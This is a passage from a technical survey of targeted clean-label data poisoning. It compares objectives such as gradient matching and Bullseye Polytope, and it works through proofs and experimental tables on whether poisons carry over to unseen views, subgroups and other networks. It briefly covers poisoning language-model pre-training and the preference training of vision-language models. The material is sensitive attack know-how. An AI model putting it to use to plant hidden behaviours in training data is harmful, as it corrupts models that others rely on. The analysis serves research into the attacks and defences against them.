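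Geiping and colleagues compared objectives by changing only the objective in their method and training ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, from scratch on CIFAR-10. Gradient matching succeeded in 90% of attempts, the Bullseye Polytope objective in 3.75% and feature collision in 1.25%. On a six-layer network, with a looser limit on pixel changes, the success rates were 86%, 79% and 53%. The two older objectives thus failed mainly on the deeper network.

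The poisons from gradient matching were spread out in feature space much like clean images, rather than gathered around the target. In one test, a filter that removed 500 outlying images caught 248 poisons, while removing 500 images at random would have caught about 200.

Geiping and colleagues also prove that if the victim's training gradient stays aligned with *g*ₜ at almost every step, and the steps are small enough, the target's loss under the poison class keeps falling until its gradient vanishes. They call the alignment the strongest assumption, because they match gradients at one set of parameters and the victim's network passes through many others. In their measurements, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data and became negative on clean data. The proof does not guarantee that the target reaches the poison class, because the loss can stop falling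 before then.

Small changes to the poisons can spoil the gradient match. The attack always succeeded when the victim trained on the images unaltered. Success fell to 32.5% when the victim randomly shifted and mirrored them, and recovered to 91% when the attacker applied the same edits while crafting the poisons. Because these edits changed the poisons rather than the target, the results don't measure whether the attack works on other images of the target, but they show how much a slight displacement can alter a gradient.

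Without a limit on pixel changes, the ideal poison would be the target image itself. Gradient matching against one photograph therefore approximates adding that photograph to the training set under the wrong label. How well the attack carries over to other photographs of the same subject should depend largely on how much a network learns about one photograph from another.

### How alike the gradients are within a class

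Gradients of images from the same class can differ a lot. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) studies images altered so that networks learn nothing useful from them, and for comparison it measures gradients in a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. The average cosine between the gradients of two images of the same class ranged from 0.10 to 0.20 across the ten classes. If a poison's gradient pointed exactly along the target's, and a typical class member's gradient were as long as the target's, one training step on the poison would lower the class member's loss by only 10% to 20% as much as the target's.

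This estimate is probably too low for poisoning, because those gradients were computed with the images' true labels. If every airplane were labeled "frog", a confident network would make nearly the same error on all of them, scoring "airplane" too high and "frog" too low. This shared error should make the gradients more alike. The averages also cover all pairs within a class, and two photographs of the same airplane probably have more similar gradients than most pairs do.

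*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports instead that, in networks trained on digits and on CIFAR-10, gradient similarity became high within classes and almost zero between them. The test compared only 100 images per dataset and used its own related measure, which may explain why the result differs. The paper also describes a network trained on a curve with sudden jumps, in which two inputs on either side of a jump could be very close together and still have very different gradients. A poison could likewise affect two photographs that look almost the same differently if the network's output depends strongly on the small difference between them.

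### Why the length of a gradient matters

Chen and colleagues, who wanted poisons that work on unseen views of an object, argue that matching the gradient's direction is not enough. A trained network already classifies a frog labeled "frog" correctly, so that image produces a very small gradient, while a car labeled "frog" produces a large one. If the attacker turns the frog's gradient in the right direction but leaves it small, the clean images' gradients can outweigh it.

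Their Proposition 1 compares two sets of poisons. Let *g*ₜ now be the average gradient of the known photographs of the object, each labeled with the poison class. One set of poisons has the gradient *g*ₛ and the other has *g*ₗ. Both make the same angle with *g*ₜ, with cosine *c* greater than zero, but *g*ₗ lies closer to *g*ₜ. The proposition also assumes that *g*ₛ is shorter than *c* times the length of *g*ₜ. The victim takes one step on either set. For another image *x* with gradient *g*(*x*), the step along *g*ₗ then leads to a lower loss under the poison class whenever

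$$\|g(x)-g_t\|\ <\ \frac{\langle g_t,\ g_l-g_s\rangle}{\|g_l-g_s\|}$$

This condition describes a ball around *g*ₜ, and the right-hand side is its radius. The proof has three steps:

1. A gradient of length *r* with cosine *c* lies at a squared distance of *r*² − 2*rc*‖*g*ₜ‖ + ‖*g*ₜ‖² from *g*ₜ. This distance shrinks as *r* grows toward *c*‖*g*ₜ‖. Since *g*ₛ is shorter than that, *g*ₗ can be closer only if it is longer. It follows that ⟨*g*ₜ, *g*ₗ − *g*ₛ⟩ is positive, and so is the radius.
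2. One step lowers the loss on *x* by about η times the inner product of *g*(*x*) and the poison gradient. The longer gradient therefore does more if ⟨*g*(*x*), *g*ₗ − *g*ₛ⟩ is positive.
3. Write *g*(*x*) as *g*ₜ + δ. The inner product becomes ⟨*g*ₜ, *g*ₗ − *g*ₛ⟩ + ⟨δ, *g*ₗ − *g*ₛ⟩. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is never below −‖δ‖‖*g*ₗ − *g*ₛ‖, so the sum stays positive as long as δ is shorter than the radius.

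If the two poison gradients point in exactly the same direction, the radius is *c*‖*g*ₜ‖. For example, suppose there are two parameters, the step size is 0.01 and *g*ₜ is (10, 0). The short poison gradient is (0.8, 0.6), and the long one is five times that, (4, 3). Both have a cosine of 0.8 with *g*ₜ, so the radius is 8.

| Image | Gradient | Distance from *g*ₜ | Fall in loss, short gradient | Fall in loss, long gradient |
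|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target average | (10, 0) | 0 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Close view | (6, 4) | 5.7 | 0.072 | 0.36 |
| Farther view | (2, 9) | 12.0 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| Opposed view | (3, −8) | 10.6 | −0.024 | −0.12 |

The longer gradient multiplies every effect by five. It also helps the attacker with the farther view, which lies outside the ball, because lying inside the ball is sufficient but not necessary. For the opposed view, it makes the loss under the poison class rise faster. In this example, the gradient's direction determines whether a view moves toward the poison class or away from it, and its length determines how strongly.

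Chen and colleagues state that *c* is close to 1 and conclude that the ball covers a very large area. But even when *c* is 1, a gradient of the same length as *g*ₜ falls inside the ball only if it points within 60 degrees of *g*ₜ (a cosine above 0.5). When *c* is 0.5, the limit is about 29 degrees. The proof doesn't address whether other views of a car meet this condition, which has to be tested empirically.

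The proposition has other limits. It covers a single step, whereas training the victim takes thousands. It also drops the remainder, which is the error from treating the loss as linear over the step. That error typically grows with the square of the step's length, so it tends to be larger for the longer gradient, the one the proposition favors. Finally, the proposition only compares losses, so a view can have a lower loss after one attack than after another and still be classified correctly after both.

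### Matching direction and length together

To match both properties, Chen and colleagues combine the cosine objective, *D*₍cos₎, with the squared distance between the poison and target gradients, *D*₍ED₎. The two are on very different scales. The distance term often exceeds 10,000 on ResNet-18, while the cosine term can't exceed 2, so simply adding them would leave the cosine with almost no influence. They tried two remedies:

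$$D_{\text{add}}=\frac{\sqrt{D_{\text{ED}}}}{\|g_t\|}+D_{\cos}\qquad\qquad D_{\text{mul}}=D_{\text{ED}}\cdot D_{\cos}$$

The sum divides the distance by the length of the target gradient. The product doesn't need this scaling, because reducing either factor by a given percentage reduces the product by the same percentage. Minimizing the product matched the direction better, while minimizing the sum reduced the distance more. On unseen views of cars, the product outperformed direction matching on every network that Chen and colleagues tested.

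Matching the distance alone gives mixed results. With a single target image and ResNet-18, Geiping and colleagues succeeded in 61% of attempts using distance and 91% using direction. Distance did better only in much narrower versions of the network. Chen and colleagues also ran the single-image benchmark, crafting all the poisons on ResNet-18:

| Objective | Victim uses ResNet-18 | Victim uses VGG11 |
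|---|---|---|
| Direction only | 45% | 8% |
| Distance only | 19% | 30% |
| Product | 52% | 20% |

Proposition 1 compares poisons that are equally well aligned, so these results don't contradict it. An attacker who minimizes distance alone may end up with a longer gradient that points in a worse direction.

### The same reasoning in newer models

The inner-product argument doesn't depend on images or on classification. *Winter Soldier* (2025) applies gradient matching to the initial training of language models, using poison text whose gradient resembles that of a secret sequence.

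In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attack models that answer questions about pictures. They target direct preference optimization, a training stage in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. The attacker slightly alters some of the images and leaves the questions, answers and preferences correct. In one task, the attacker tries to make the model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. Across tasks, the attack succeeded in up to 98% of cases with 2% of the data poisoned, measured on images that Jian and Yang had not used to craft the poisons. The effect therefore carried over to new images, but they crafted the poisons against a set of target images, so the result doesn't show how far a poison aimed at one photograph would reach.

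Their analysis also keeps the remainder that Chen and colleagues drop. They measure the model's average preference for the correct answer over the wrong one, and prove that one step changes it by at most

$$-(\text{first-order effect})+\frac{L}{2}\,\|\text{step}\|^2$$

where the first-order effect comes from inner products like those above and *L* limits how fast the gradient can change. If the first term outweighs the second, the preference for the correct answer must fall. The guarantee covers the average over the attacker's own images for one step. It doesn't cover each image separately or any new photograph.

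Training all the layers doesn't protect against every kind of poisoning. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, solve a one-neuron model of a backdoor attack exactly. An attacker who uses a hundredth as many poisons needs a trigger ten times as strong if the features are fixed, but only about three times as strong if the neuron can adapt its feature to the data. In experiments with neural networks on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, weaker triggers also sufficed when the features could change.

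The trigger probably explains the contrast with the failed single poison of Shafahi and colleagues, because a feature that detects the trigger both fits the training data and helps the attacker. In a targeted attack, only something like the faint overlay can serve the same purpose.

### From one step to a full training run

In principle, adding up the inner products over every step of a finished training run gives an estimate of how much the poisons affected the result for a particular photograph. Predicting the total in advance is much harder, because the gradients change during training. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* tracked the cosine between the gradients of clean images and those of their altered versions while a network trained on the altered ones. With the paper's own method of altering images, the cosine fell from 0.63 at the start to −0.08 after ten passes through the data.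 This shows that an alignment measured at one point in training can later disappear or reverse, although the alteration was not targeted poisoning.

Theories that cover a full training run tend to predict averages. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) study how a language model's overall quality declines as the share of poisoned data grows, and they explicitly leave aside success on a chosen target. They prove that if the loss is smooth and the clean model is at its optimum, a small share ε of poison moves the parameters in proportion to ε but usually raises the average loss only in proportion to ε². In their training runs, however, the decline in quality followed a non-integer power of ε, which this smooth theory can't produce.

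Where the smooth theory applies, it helps explain how a target can flip while accuracy barely changes. At the parameters that minimize the average loss, the gradients for individual images average to zero, but each gradient need not be zero. A small change in the parameters can therefore push some cars toward "frog" and others away from it, each in proportion to ε, while the average loss stays almost the same.

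## Experiments on other views of the same object

The most direct way to test whether a poison works on other images of the same object is to photograph the object many times, craft the poison from some of the photographs and try it on the rest. Two research groups have done this with cars. An older experiment with a dog was similar but did not set aside any photographs for testing.

### One altered image and thirty photographs of a dog

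Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, wanted to trace a model's predictions to individual training examples. They used the same dog-and-fish task and frozen feature extractor that Shafahi and colleagues used a year later. Koh and Liang's clean model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly.

To attack a test image, they estimated how a small change to the pixels of one training image would alter the loss on the test image after retraining. Their estimate is

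$$-\frac{1}{n}\;g^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

where *n* is the number of training images, *z* is the training image, *L* is its loss and *g* is the gradient of the test image's loss. The last factor, ∇ₓ∇_θ*L*(*z*), describes how the training image's own gradient changes when its pixels change. *H* contains the second derivatives of the training loss, which measure how tightly the training data constrain the parameters in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse of *H* gives the most weight to directions in which they constrain the parameters least. Koh and Liang nudged the pixels so as to raise the loss on the test image, retrained the final layer, and repeated this 100 times.

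When each test image was attacked separately, altering one training image was enough to flip the model's prediction on 335 of the 591 test images, or 57%. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. The changes were so small that saving the altered picture in an ordinary image file, which rounds each pixel value to 8 bits, would erase them. The result therefore shows how sensitive the model was, but nobody could carry out this attack by putting ordinary pictures on the web. Later methods shift pixel values by 8 or 16 whole steps on the 8-bit scale.

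For the group test, Koh and Liang collected 30 photographs of Koh's dog in various poses and backgrounds. They replaced the loss on one test image with the average loss over all 30 and again altered a single training image. After retraining, the model's prediction changed on 16 of the 30 photographs.

The attack was calculated using all 30 photographs, so the 16 it succeeded on don't show that poisoning carries over to photographs it wasn't aimed at. The test does show that one poisoned image can push many photographs of the same animal across the decision boundary together, although it failed on the other 14. The altered image was also unusually well suited to the attack because it contained both a dog and a fish. The clean model gave it a confidence of 77%, the lowest of any training image, and the next lowest was 90%. An image classified with low confidence has a high loss, so it has more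 influence on the model's parameters.

Koh and Liang's explanation of their attacks fits the geometry of frozen features. Their alterations were less than 1% of the typical distance between a training image and its class average when measured in pixels, but about as large as that distance when measured in features. The alterations moved the features in a direction along which the training images hardly vary, and the model overfitted in that direction. If photographs of one dog share a component in such a direction, their scores will change together. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more training images, which leave fewer directions unconstrained.

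### Five poisons and a rotating car

Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether poisons crafted from some views of a car also worked on other views of it. They used the Multi-View Car dataset, which shows each of 20 cars rotating through a full circle in steps of 3 to 4 degrees, and shrank the images to 32 × 32 pixels to match CIFAR-10. They gave the attacker between one and ten views, spaced evenly around the car, and tested the poisons on the remaining views. To craft poisons from several views, they averaged the features of the known views and ran Bullseye Polytope with that average in place of the target's features. The attacker had five poisons regardless of the number of known views.

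With frozen features, poisons crafted from several views succeeded on 49.56% of the unseen photographs. Poisons crafted from one view succeeded on about a third of them, a drop of more than 16 points. When the victim retrained the whole network, increasing the number of known views from one to five raised success on unseen angles by 12 points. With five known views, Bullseye Polytope did 14 points better than the older convex polytope attack.

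The one-third success rate on other views is low partly because these poisons often fail even on the image they were made for. The attacker in these experiments didn't have the victim's feature extractor and crafted the poisons on substitutes. In a separate test on CIFAR-10's own pictures, Aghakhani and colleagues aimed poisons at single images of cars, with "frog" as the poison class, and succeeded on the known image in 20 of 40 trials. If poisons succeed about as often on a known view in the Multi-View set, changing the angle reduces successes by roughly a third. This estimate is rough because the 40 trials covered five car pictures on eight networks each and used a slightly stronger version of the attack.

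Aghakhani and colleagues also found that attacks failed on particular targets mainly because the victim's training data contained clean images of the true class very close to the target in feature space. In most of these cases, the model even assigned some of the poisons to the true class. An angle from which the target looks like a typical CIFAR-10 car probably has more of these clean neighbours than an unusual angle does, which would make the attack more likely to fail from that angle.

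### Why more views help

Aghakhani and colleagues give two reasons for averaging: a good feature extractor places photographs of one object close together, and the average of their features keeps what the photographs have in common. The earlier rule for frozen features can be used to calculate how much averaging should help in a simple case.

Suppose the features of every view consist of a part common to all views of the car and a part specific to that view. Let the two parts have equal length, and let the specific parts be at right angles to the common part and to each other. Averaging *N* views leaves the common part intact and reduces the squared length of the specific part to 1/*N* of what it was. A poison matched to the average then has its full effect on every known view. On an unseen view, its effect is the fraction

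$$\frac{f(p)\cdot f(z)}{\|f(p)\|^2}=\frac{1}{1+1/N}=\frac{N}{N+1}$$

If all views score 1 on the clean model and training lowers the poison's score to −1, the unseen view scores 1 − 2*N*/(*N* + 1). The last column of the table gives the greatest possible distance between an unseen angle and the nearest known one when the known views are evenly spaced.

| Known views | Effect on an unseen view | Its new score | Farthest from a known angle |
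|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 180° |
| 2 | 67% | −0.33 | 90° |
| 5 | 83% | −0.67 | 36° |
| 10 | 91% | −0.82 | 18° |

With one known view, the unseen view lands exactly on the decision boundary, so small differences between photographs determine whether its classification flips. Adding a second known view helps the attack more than adding any later one.

The example treats all unseen views alike, but neighbouring angles of a real car share much more than its front and back do. A poison made from one view should therefore work best at nearby angles. Adding evenly spaced views also leaves fewer angles far from a known one, which would raise success even if averaging did nothing to isolate what the views have in common. Each added view both increased the averaging and brought the known views closer to the unseen ones, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. A test could separate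 them by using known views from one side of the car and test views from the other.

### Ten known views and a network trained from scratch

*Can Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks Generalize?* (Chen and colleagues, December 2024, revised 2025) instead tested victim models that train every layer from random starting values. When gradient matching used a single known view of a car, the attack succeeded mainly at angles near that view.

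In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, the attacker had ten photographs of the car and knew the design of the victim's network. The attacker poisoned 500 images, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, shifting pixels by up to 16 steps. The researchers ran ten trials for each combination of network and objective, each with a randomly chosen car and new starting values. Clean models classified at most 1.11% of the car photographs as the poison class, so nearly all of the success below comes from the poisons. The figures are percentages of unseen views.

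| Network | Average features | Gradient direction | Gradient distance | Direction × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet (five convolutional layers) | 47.75 | 30.38 | 75.43 | 76.48 |
| VGG11 | 15.40 | 75.15 | 77.30 | 84.44 |
| ResNet-18 | 28.00 | 82.40 | 87.29 | 90.13 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 45.93 | 67.03 | 68.09 | 81.87 |

When the attacker used ten photographs of a car instead of one, Geiping and colleagues' objective, which matches the gradient's direction, succeeded on 82.40% of unseen views on ResNet-18. The attacker did not need a new method to reach most angles of the car.

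The product of direction and distance did better than direction alone on every network, by an average of 19.49 points. The ConvNet's gain of 46.10 points accounts for more than half of that average. The gains on the other three networks ranged from 7.73 to 14.84 points and averaged 10.6. But matching distance alone reached 75.43% on the ConvNet, so multiplying by the direction term added only about one point there.

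Chen and colleagues suggest why a small network behaves differently. In a small network, the attacker may be able to make the poison gradient almost equal to the target gradient, so the two also point in nearly the same direction. In a larger network, the attacker can't get the gradients that close, and reducing the distance between them no longer aligns their directions as well. The ConvNet's 30.38% may also have little to do with viewing angles, because poisons that fail on the known views will usually fail on the unseen ones too.

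Differences of a few percentage points in the table could come from which cars the researchers happened to pick. Each trial tests around 90 photographs, but results for photographs of the same car probably tend to agree, so the effective sample size for each percentage is closer to ten cars than to 900 photographs.

### A different ranking from the single-image test

The objectives rank differently on the image used for crafting than on unseen views. In the single-image benchmark with ResNet-18, matching distance succeeded less than half as often as matching direction. With the same network on unseen views of cars, matching distance did better, at 87.29% against 82.40%.

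Retraining gives a similar contrast. While crafting the poisons, Chen and colleagues periodically retrained the attacker's own model on the unfinished poisons, so that the model's gradients would reflect the poisons' effect. With ten known views, more rounds of retraining raised success on unseen angles, up to a point. In the standard single-image benchmark, retraining lowered success on ResNet-18 from 52% to 38%. The two tests also differed in other ways, including the pixel limit, which was 16 steps for the cars and 8 for the benchmark. Still, an attacker relying on the benchmark would have rejected both distance matching and retraining, and a defender would have had a poor idea of which attacks work on other photographs.

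### Did the poison spread to other cars?

An attack that succeeds on 90% of a car's unseen views probably does not do so by making the network misclassify cars in general. With the product objective, ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images fell from 92.15% to 91.99%, a net loss of about 16 images in 10,000. Even if all the lost images were cars, they would be less than 2% of the 1,000 cars in the test set.

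The net figure could hide some cars that became misclassified while other images became correctly classified, but it is unlikely to hide hundreds. The poison therefore affected one car from nearly every angle but left most CIFAR-10 cars unaffected. The other 19 cars in the Multi-View dataset are a harder test, because their photographs come from the same source as that car's and may share their framing and background. CIFAR-10 accuracy doesn't measure whether the poison affected those cars.

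### Why edited copies did not replace new photographs

Chen and colleagues found that applying random edits to the known photographs while crafting poisons with standard gradient matching lowered the attack's success on unseen views. They were testing whether an attacker with few photographs could make more by editing the ones they have.

They attribute this to the edits not matching changes in the physical world. The attacker can shift each pixel in the poisons only slightly, which limits how much the poisons can make the network learn. If the attacker designs the poisons to work on edited copies as well, some of that limited effect goes to variations that no real photograph will show.

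Their training procedure mirrors images at random and shifts them by up to four pixels, filling the gap with a blank strip. If Chen and colleagues edited the known photographs in the same way, many of the copies had a blank strip that no test photograph has. Shifting a picture also can't show a door that was hidden from the camera, whereas turning the car can. Mirroring is a partial exception, because the mirror image of a nearly symmetrical car resembles a view from its other side. The overall result suggests that this benefit was too small to make up for the edits' other limitations.

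Editing the training images had the opposite effect. Most training procedures randomly mirror and shift every training image, poisons included, and an attacker can simulate this while crafting. Chen and colleagues compared the possible combinations on ResNet-18, again measuring success on unseen views:

| Victim edits training images | Attacker simulates the edits | Direction | Distance | Direction × distance |
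|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 82.40% | 87.29% | 90.13% |
| No | No | 39.26% | 81.17% | 79.42% |
| No | Yes | 12.14% | 29.13% | 33.57% |

For direction matching, success was more than twice as high when both sides used the edits as when neither did. Geiping and colleagues had found slightly lower success with the edits when testing on the identical target image. The two studies differ in more than the test image, but the edits plausibly make poisons slightly less precise and more general. A network that sees each poison in many positions can't rely on exact pixel locations, so what it learns from the poison may apply to more views.

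In the bottom row, the attacker expected the edits but the victim didn't use them, and the attack lost more than half of its successes under every objective. Knowing the training procedure mattered more here than choosing the best objective.

### Changed backgrounds and larger datasets

The car photographs differ mainly in viewing angle, and Chen and colleagues call the variation moderate. They therefore made a second collection by photographing five kinds of household object (cups, computer mice, tripods, laptops and keyboards) against different backgrounds and in different lighting. The attack succeeded on 54.92% of the unseen photographs.

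Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the smuggler's bag, and its success rate is well below the 76% to 90% that the product objective reached on cars. The objects and the conditions both changed, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop each caused. Background and lighting are an obvious explanation, because a network can learn to associate part of a background with the poison class, and that association no longer helps the attack once the object moves to another table. Photographing the same cup at many angles, first in one setting and then in several, would separate the effect of the setting from that of the object.

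Chen and colleagues also tested ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger than CIFAR-10's and fall into 1,000 classes. ImageNet has separate classes for convertibles and sports cars, so even a clean model could assign the same car to different classes depending on the angle. The researchers therefore kept only five cars that belonged in "sports car" from every viewpoint.

Training on all of ImageNet takes a lot of computation, so the researchers ran only single trials, which gave success rates of 99.21% and 100%. In this test the attacker trained their own model for 60 passes through the data and the victim trained for 120, so the poisons still worked when the victim trained for twice as long. The results show that poisons can work on almost every view of an object in a dataset of this size, but not how often they do, since another car or another set of starting values might have given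 a much lower success rate.

### When the network is unknown too

All the percentages so far from Chen and colleagues are for an attacker who knows the network's design. Chen and colleagues also crafted poisons on one network and tested them on another, again with unseen views of the cars, so these experiments test carry-over and cross-model transfer together. One of the networks, LeViT-384, includes attention layers and differs most from the others.

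| Crafted on | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim | LeViT-384 victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 90.13% | 40.78% | 17.18% | 10.10% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 60.68% | 81.87% | 30.60% | 15.70% |
| VGG11 | 80.17% | 74.42% | 84.44% | 61.09% |
| LeViT-384 | 32.89% | 14.03% | 57.32% | 81.97% |

Poisons crafted on ResNet-18, the usual choice in this research, did best against their own network and worst against the others. For these poisons, a change of network was a much larger obstacle than an unseen angle. With ten known views, the attack failed on about a tenth of the unseen angles when the victim used ResNet-18, and on more than four fifths when the victim used VGG11.

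Poisons crafted on VGG11 did much better, reaching at least 61% of unseen views on every network. Chen and colleagues point out that VGG11 lacks residual modules, the shortcuts that let a network such as ResNet-18 pass information around a layer, but they didn't test whether this is the cause. Against the three other networks, VGG11's poisons averaged 71.89% when the objective was the product and 51.31% when it was direction alone.

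### How often attacks fail on other views

A poison crafted from one photograph often fails on other views of the same object. In the experiments of Aghakhani and colleagues, it failed on about two thirds of the other views, although many of those failures would probably have happened on the known view as well. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, it worked mainly near the known angle. For a poison crafted from ten photographs of a car against a known network, success on unseen views depended on the objective. Averaging features worked on fewer than half of the unseen views on every network, and matching direction worked on most of them on three of the four networks. Matching distance worked on at least 68% on all four networks, and the product worked on at least 76%.

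The contrast between the two studies overstates the effect of the extra photographs. Poisons made up 1% of the victim's training data in both, but Aghakhani and colleagues used five poisons and Chen and colleagues used 500. The victims also trained differently, and only Aghakhani and colleagues averaged their results over several networks that the attacker couldn't inspect. The comparisons within each study are more reliable, and they agree on the direction of the effect.

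The single-photograph results matter more when the attacker doesn't control the object. A smuggler who owns the bag can easily photograph it ten times, but an attacker who has seen an object in only one published picture has just that picture to work with. The edited copies did not make up for the missing photographs.

All the cars came from one collection of 20, and Aghakhani and colleagues used only the 14 that clean models recognised reliably. They wanted pessimistic results, and a well-recognised car should be harder to flip. Chen and colleagues may have made the attack easier by training their main victim models on CIFAR-10, because the training data then contained many clean cars but no clean photographs of the target car. If a model had already trained on ordinary pictures of the same object, the attack might fail at some angles and succeed at others, as in the three-feature example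 for frozen features.

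## What it costs to reach several images, a subgroup or a class

An attacker can design poisons to affect more than one object from the start. Researchers have done this for several unrelated images, for subgroups such as one species of bird, and for whole classes. What an attack requires depends largely on how much the targeted images have in common. When they share little, the attacker needs control over the labels, access to the test images or more poisons.

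### Several images at once

Geiping and colleagues picked several target images at random from one class and used gradient matching to craft one set of poisons for all of them. The victim was a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. The last column is the success rate multiplied by the number of targets.

| Targets | Poison budget | Budget per target | Success per target | Targets flipped, on average |
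|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 90% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.5% | 65% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1% | 0.25% | 36.25% | 1.45 |
| 4 | 4% | 1% | 65% | 2.6 |
| 4 | 6% | 1.5% | 46.25% | 1.85 |
| 5 | 5% | 1% | 44% | 2.2 |
| 6 | 6% | 1% | 30.83% | 1.85 |
| 8 | 4% | 0.5% | 25.62% | 2.05 |
| 16 | 4% | 0.25% | 18.12% | 2.9 |

With the budget fixed at 1%, each added target lowered the success rate for all of them, although the total number of flipped images rose slightly. Geiping and colleagues point out that a smaller share of the budget has to match each target's gradient. That can't be the only reason, because when they kept the budget at 1% per target, success still fell from 90% for one target to 65% for four and 30.83% for six.

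More poisons did not always help. With four targets, raising the budget from 4% to 6% lowered success from 65% to 46.25%. Chance may account for some of this drop, since each figure comes from only ten sets of targets. Another possible cause is that all the poisons come from the poison class, which has 5,000 training images in CIFAR-10. A 6% budget alters 3,000 of them, so the attacker must craft six times as many poisons as at 1%, and only 2,000 clean images remain in the class.

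The targets in each set shared a class. If a poison aimed at one car usually flipped other cars too, flipping sixteen cars would be hardly more difficult than flipping one. Instead, the attack flipped about three of the sixteen. Geiping and colleagues conclude that aiming at one target does little to help flip others that share only its class. The evidence for this is indirect, because they tested only the images they had used to craft the poisons.

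### Why similar targets cost less

A calculation shows how the similarity of the targets affects the attack. Suppose there are *N* targets whose gradients under the poison class all have the same length, and the cosine between any two is ρ. The attacker crafts poisons whose gradient points exactly along the sum of the target gradients.

Scale each target gradient to length 1. Its inner product with the sum is then 1 from itself plus ρ from each of the others, or 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ. The squared length of the sum is *N* times that. Dividing the inner product by the length of the sum gives the cosine between the poison gradient and each known target's gradient:

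$$\cos_{\text{known}}=\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

An unseen image that is equally similar to all the targets has an inner product of *N*ρ with the sum, so its cosine is

$$\cos_{\text{unseen}}=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}}$$

The table compares two levels of similarity. The lower one, 0.15, is in the middle of the range that *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* measured for pairs of CIFAR-10 images from the same class. The higher one, 0.6, is an invented value for closely related photographs.

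| Known targets | Known, ρ = 0.15 | Unseen, ρ = 0.15 | Known, ρ = 0.6 | Unseen, ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

Adding targets weakens the effect on each known target and strengthens the effect on unseen images, and both cosines approach the square root of ρ as *N* grows. If the targets are only loosely related, the attacker loses more than half of the effect on the known images and still has only a weak effect on unseen ones. The attacker loses little when the targets are closely related, and affects unseen images almost as strongly as known ones. The calculation covers a single training step with perfect matching, so it can't predict success rates.

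### Random targets and clustered targets

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues tested whether similar targets are easier to attack together. They ran gradient matching against 30 CIFAR-10 images from one class, chosen either at random or from a single cluster. To find clusters, they computed the images' features in a clean network, reduced the features' dimensions, and grouped images with similar features. The attacker altered 500 images, or 1% of the training set.

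Over 24 attacks of each kind, the poisoned models misclassified 7.2% of the random targets and 13.4% of the clustered ones. The best attack on a cluster flipped 95.1% of its targets, while the best attack on a random set flipped 30%. So one cluster of 30 images was about as easy to flip as a single image usually is, but most clusters were much harder. Without the best attack of each kind, the averages fall to 6.2% for random targets and 9.8% for clustered ones, so a large part of the difference comes from that one cluster.

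They also repeated the attack that Koh and Liang had aimed at 30 photographs of one dog, again altering a single training image. This time they targeted ten random sets and ten clustered sets, each with 30 photographs of different dogs. The best attack of each kind flipped every target. The next four flipped an average of about 5% of the targets in random sets and 50% in clustered ones. In both experiments, the targets were again the images used to craft the poisons, so the results show that similar images are easier to flip together but don't measure whether an attack carries over to other images.

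### One species of bird

Chen and colleagues tested unseen members of a subgroup. They gave the attacker 20 photographs of one bird species, crafted poisons for CIFAR-10 with the same methods they had used for cars, and measured success on the remaining photographs of that species, which show different birds in varied poses and surroundings.

| Network | Gradient direction | Gradient distance | Direction × distance |
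|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 14.47% | 48.46% | 50.70% |
| VGG11 | 47.45% | 58.27% | 61.72% |
| ResNet-18 | 59.94% | 65.86% | 71.24% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 37.47% | 64.20% | 65.26% |

On ResNet-18, the older objective, which matches only direction, reached 59.94% of the unseen photographs, and the objective that multiplies direction and distance reached 71.24%. The bird result shows that an attacker with a set of related photographs can also harm unseen ones, so in that case it is too strong to say, as Jagielski and colleagues did, that targeted attacks can harm only the specific images they were made for.

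A bird species was still a harder target than a car. With the product objective, success rates were 17 to 26 percentage points lower for the species than for unseen views of a car, depending on the network, even though the attacker had twice as many photographs. Success on the birds also depended more on the poison budget. Both results fit the calculation above, since photographs of different birds probably have less similar gradients than photographs of one car.

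The percentages may overstate the effect of the poisons. For the cars, Chen and colleagues checked that clean models almost never chose the poison class, but they report no such check for the birds. Any photographs that a clean model would have put in the poison class anyway count as successes. Chen and colleagues also don't report results for other species from the same collection, so it's unclear whether the poison affected only one species or many birds photographed in a similar way.

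### Poisoning a subpopulation

Jagielski and colleagues proposed a different kind of attack for reaching a subgroup, called subpopulation poisoning. As *Fragile Giants* (2024) explains the difference, a targeted attack aims at known images, whereas a subpopulation attack aims at the distribution they come from. The attacker chooses a rule 𝓕 that equals 1 for members of the subgroup and 0 for everything else. The success of the attack is the increase in the error rate on unseen members:

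$$\text{target damage}=\Pr[\text{poisoned model errs}\mid\mathcal{F}(x)=1]-\Pr[\text{clean model errs}\mid\mathcal{F}(x)=1]$$

Collateral damage is the same difference for images with 𝓕(*x*) = 0, and the attacker tries to keep it small. Any wrong prediction counts as damage, even if the predicted class isn't the label the attacker gave the poisons.

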